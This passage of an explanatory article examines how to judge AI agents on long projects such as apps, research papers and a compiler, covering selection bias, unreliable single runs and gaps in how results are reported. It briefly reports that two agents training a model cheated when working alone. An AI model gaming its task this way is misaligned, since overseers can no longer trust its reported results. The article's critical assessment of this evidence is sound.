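The contrast with the app supports the view that AI does better when success is well defined. The research agent failed despite having a newer model and a larger budget. But the two projects also had very different standards. The app only had to be simple and acceptable to Apple, whereas many trained researchers never get a paper into NeurIPS. In 2025, one of three AI-written papers submitted together to a conference workshop, an easier test, had scored above the acceptance threshold. A fairer comparison would be between a simple app and a routine piece of research.

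The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and two of them co-wrote the essay about a "growing chasm". Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have published the reviews and most of the other evidence. Bias seems unlikely to fully explain such low scores, but stronger models have come out since.

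### Choosing the project

A single success shows almost nothing about a model's reliability, because a model that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. It is also hard to compare models using only a few runs, since the same model may do well one week and badly the next. Repeating a project later is difficult too, because a new agent might find a description of the first attempt online.

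Most reports come from the people who ran the experiment. Anthropic sells the models that wrote the compiler and managed the shop, though its account of the shop was unflattering. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed ten such projects and found that almost every report lacked something important, such as public logs, the cost or a record of human help. That help can decide the outcome. In one of the ten, researchers asked two agents to train an AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents cheated when working alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

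Whole projects are selected too. Carlini chose a compiler to find out what models could "just barely achieve", and his method required nearly perfect tests. The compiler was therefore selected for both difficulty and tractability, like a benchmark task. A skeptic could just as easily pick a project that depends on AI's known weaknesses.

Selective publication can also make success look more common than it is. If 20 teams each try a project with a 10% chance of success, and only the successful ones write about it, readers will see about two successes and no failures. Researchers could prevent this by announcing each project in advance and publishing the result whatever happens. Kirgis and colleagues took a step in that direction by collecting their collaborators' predictions before the experiment. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would write a paper good enough for at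 least a weak acceptance, so their failure was not certain in advance.
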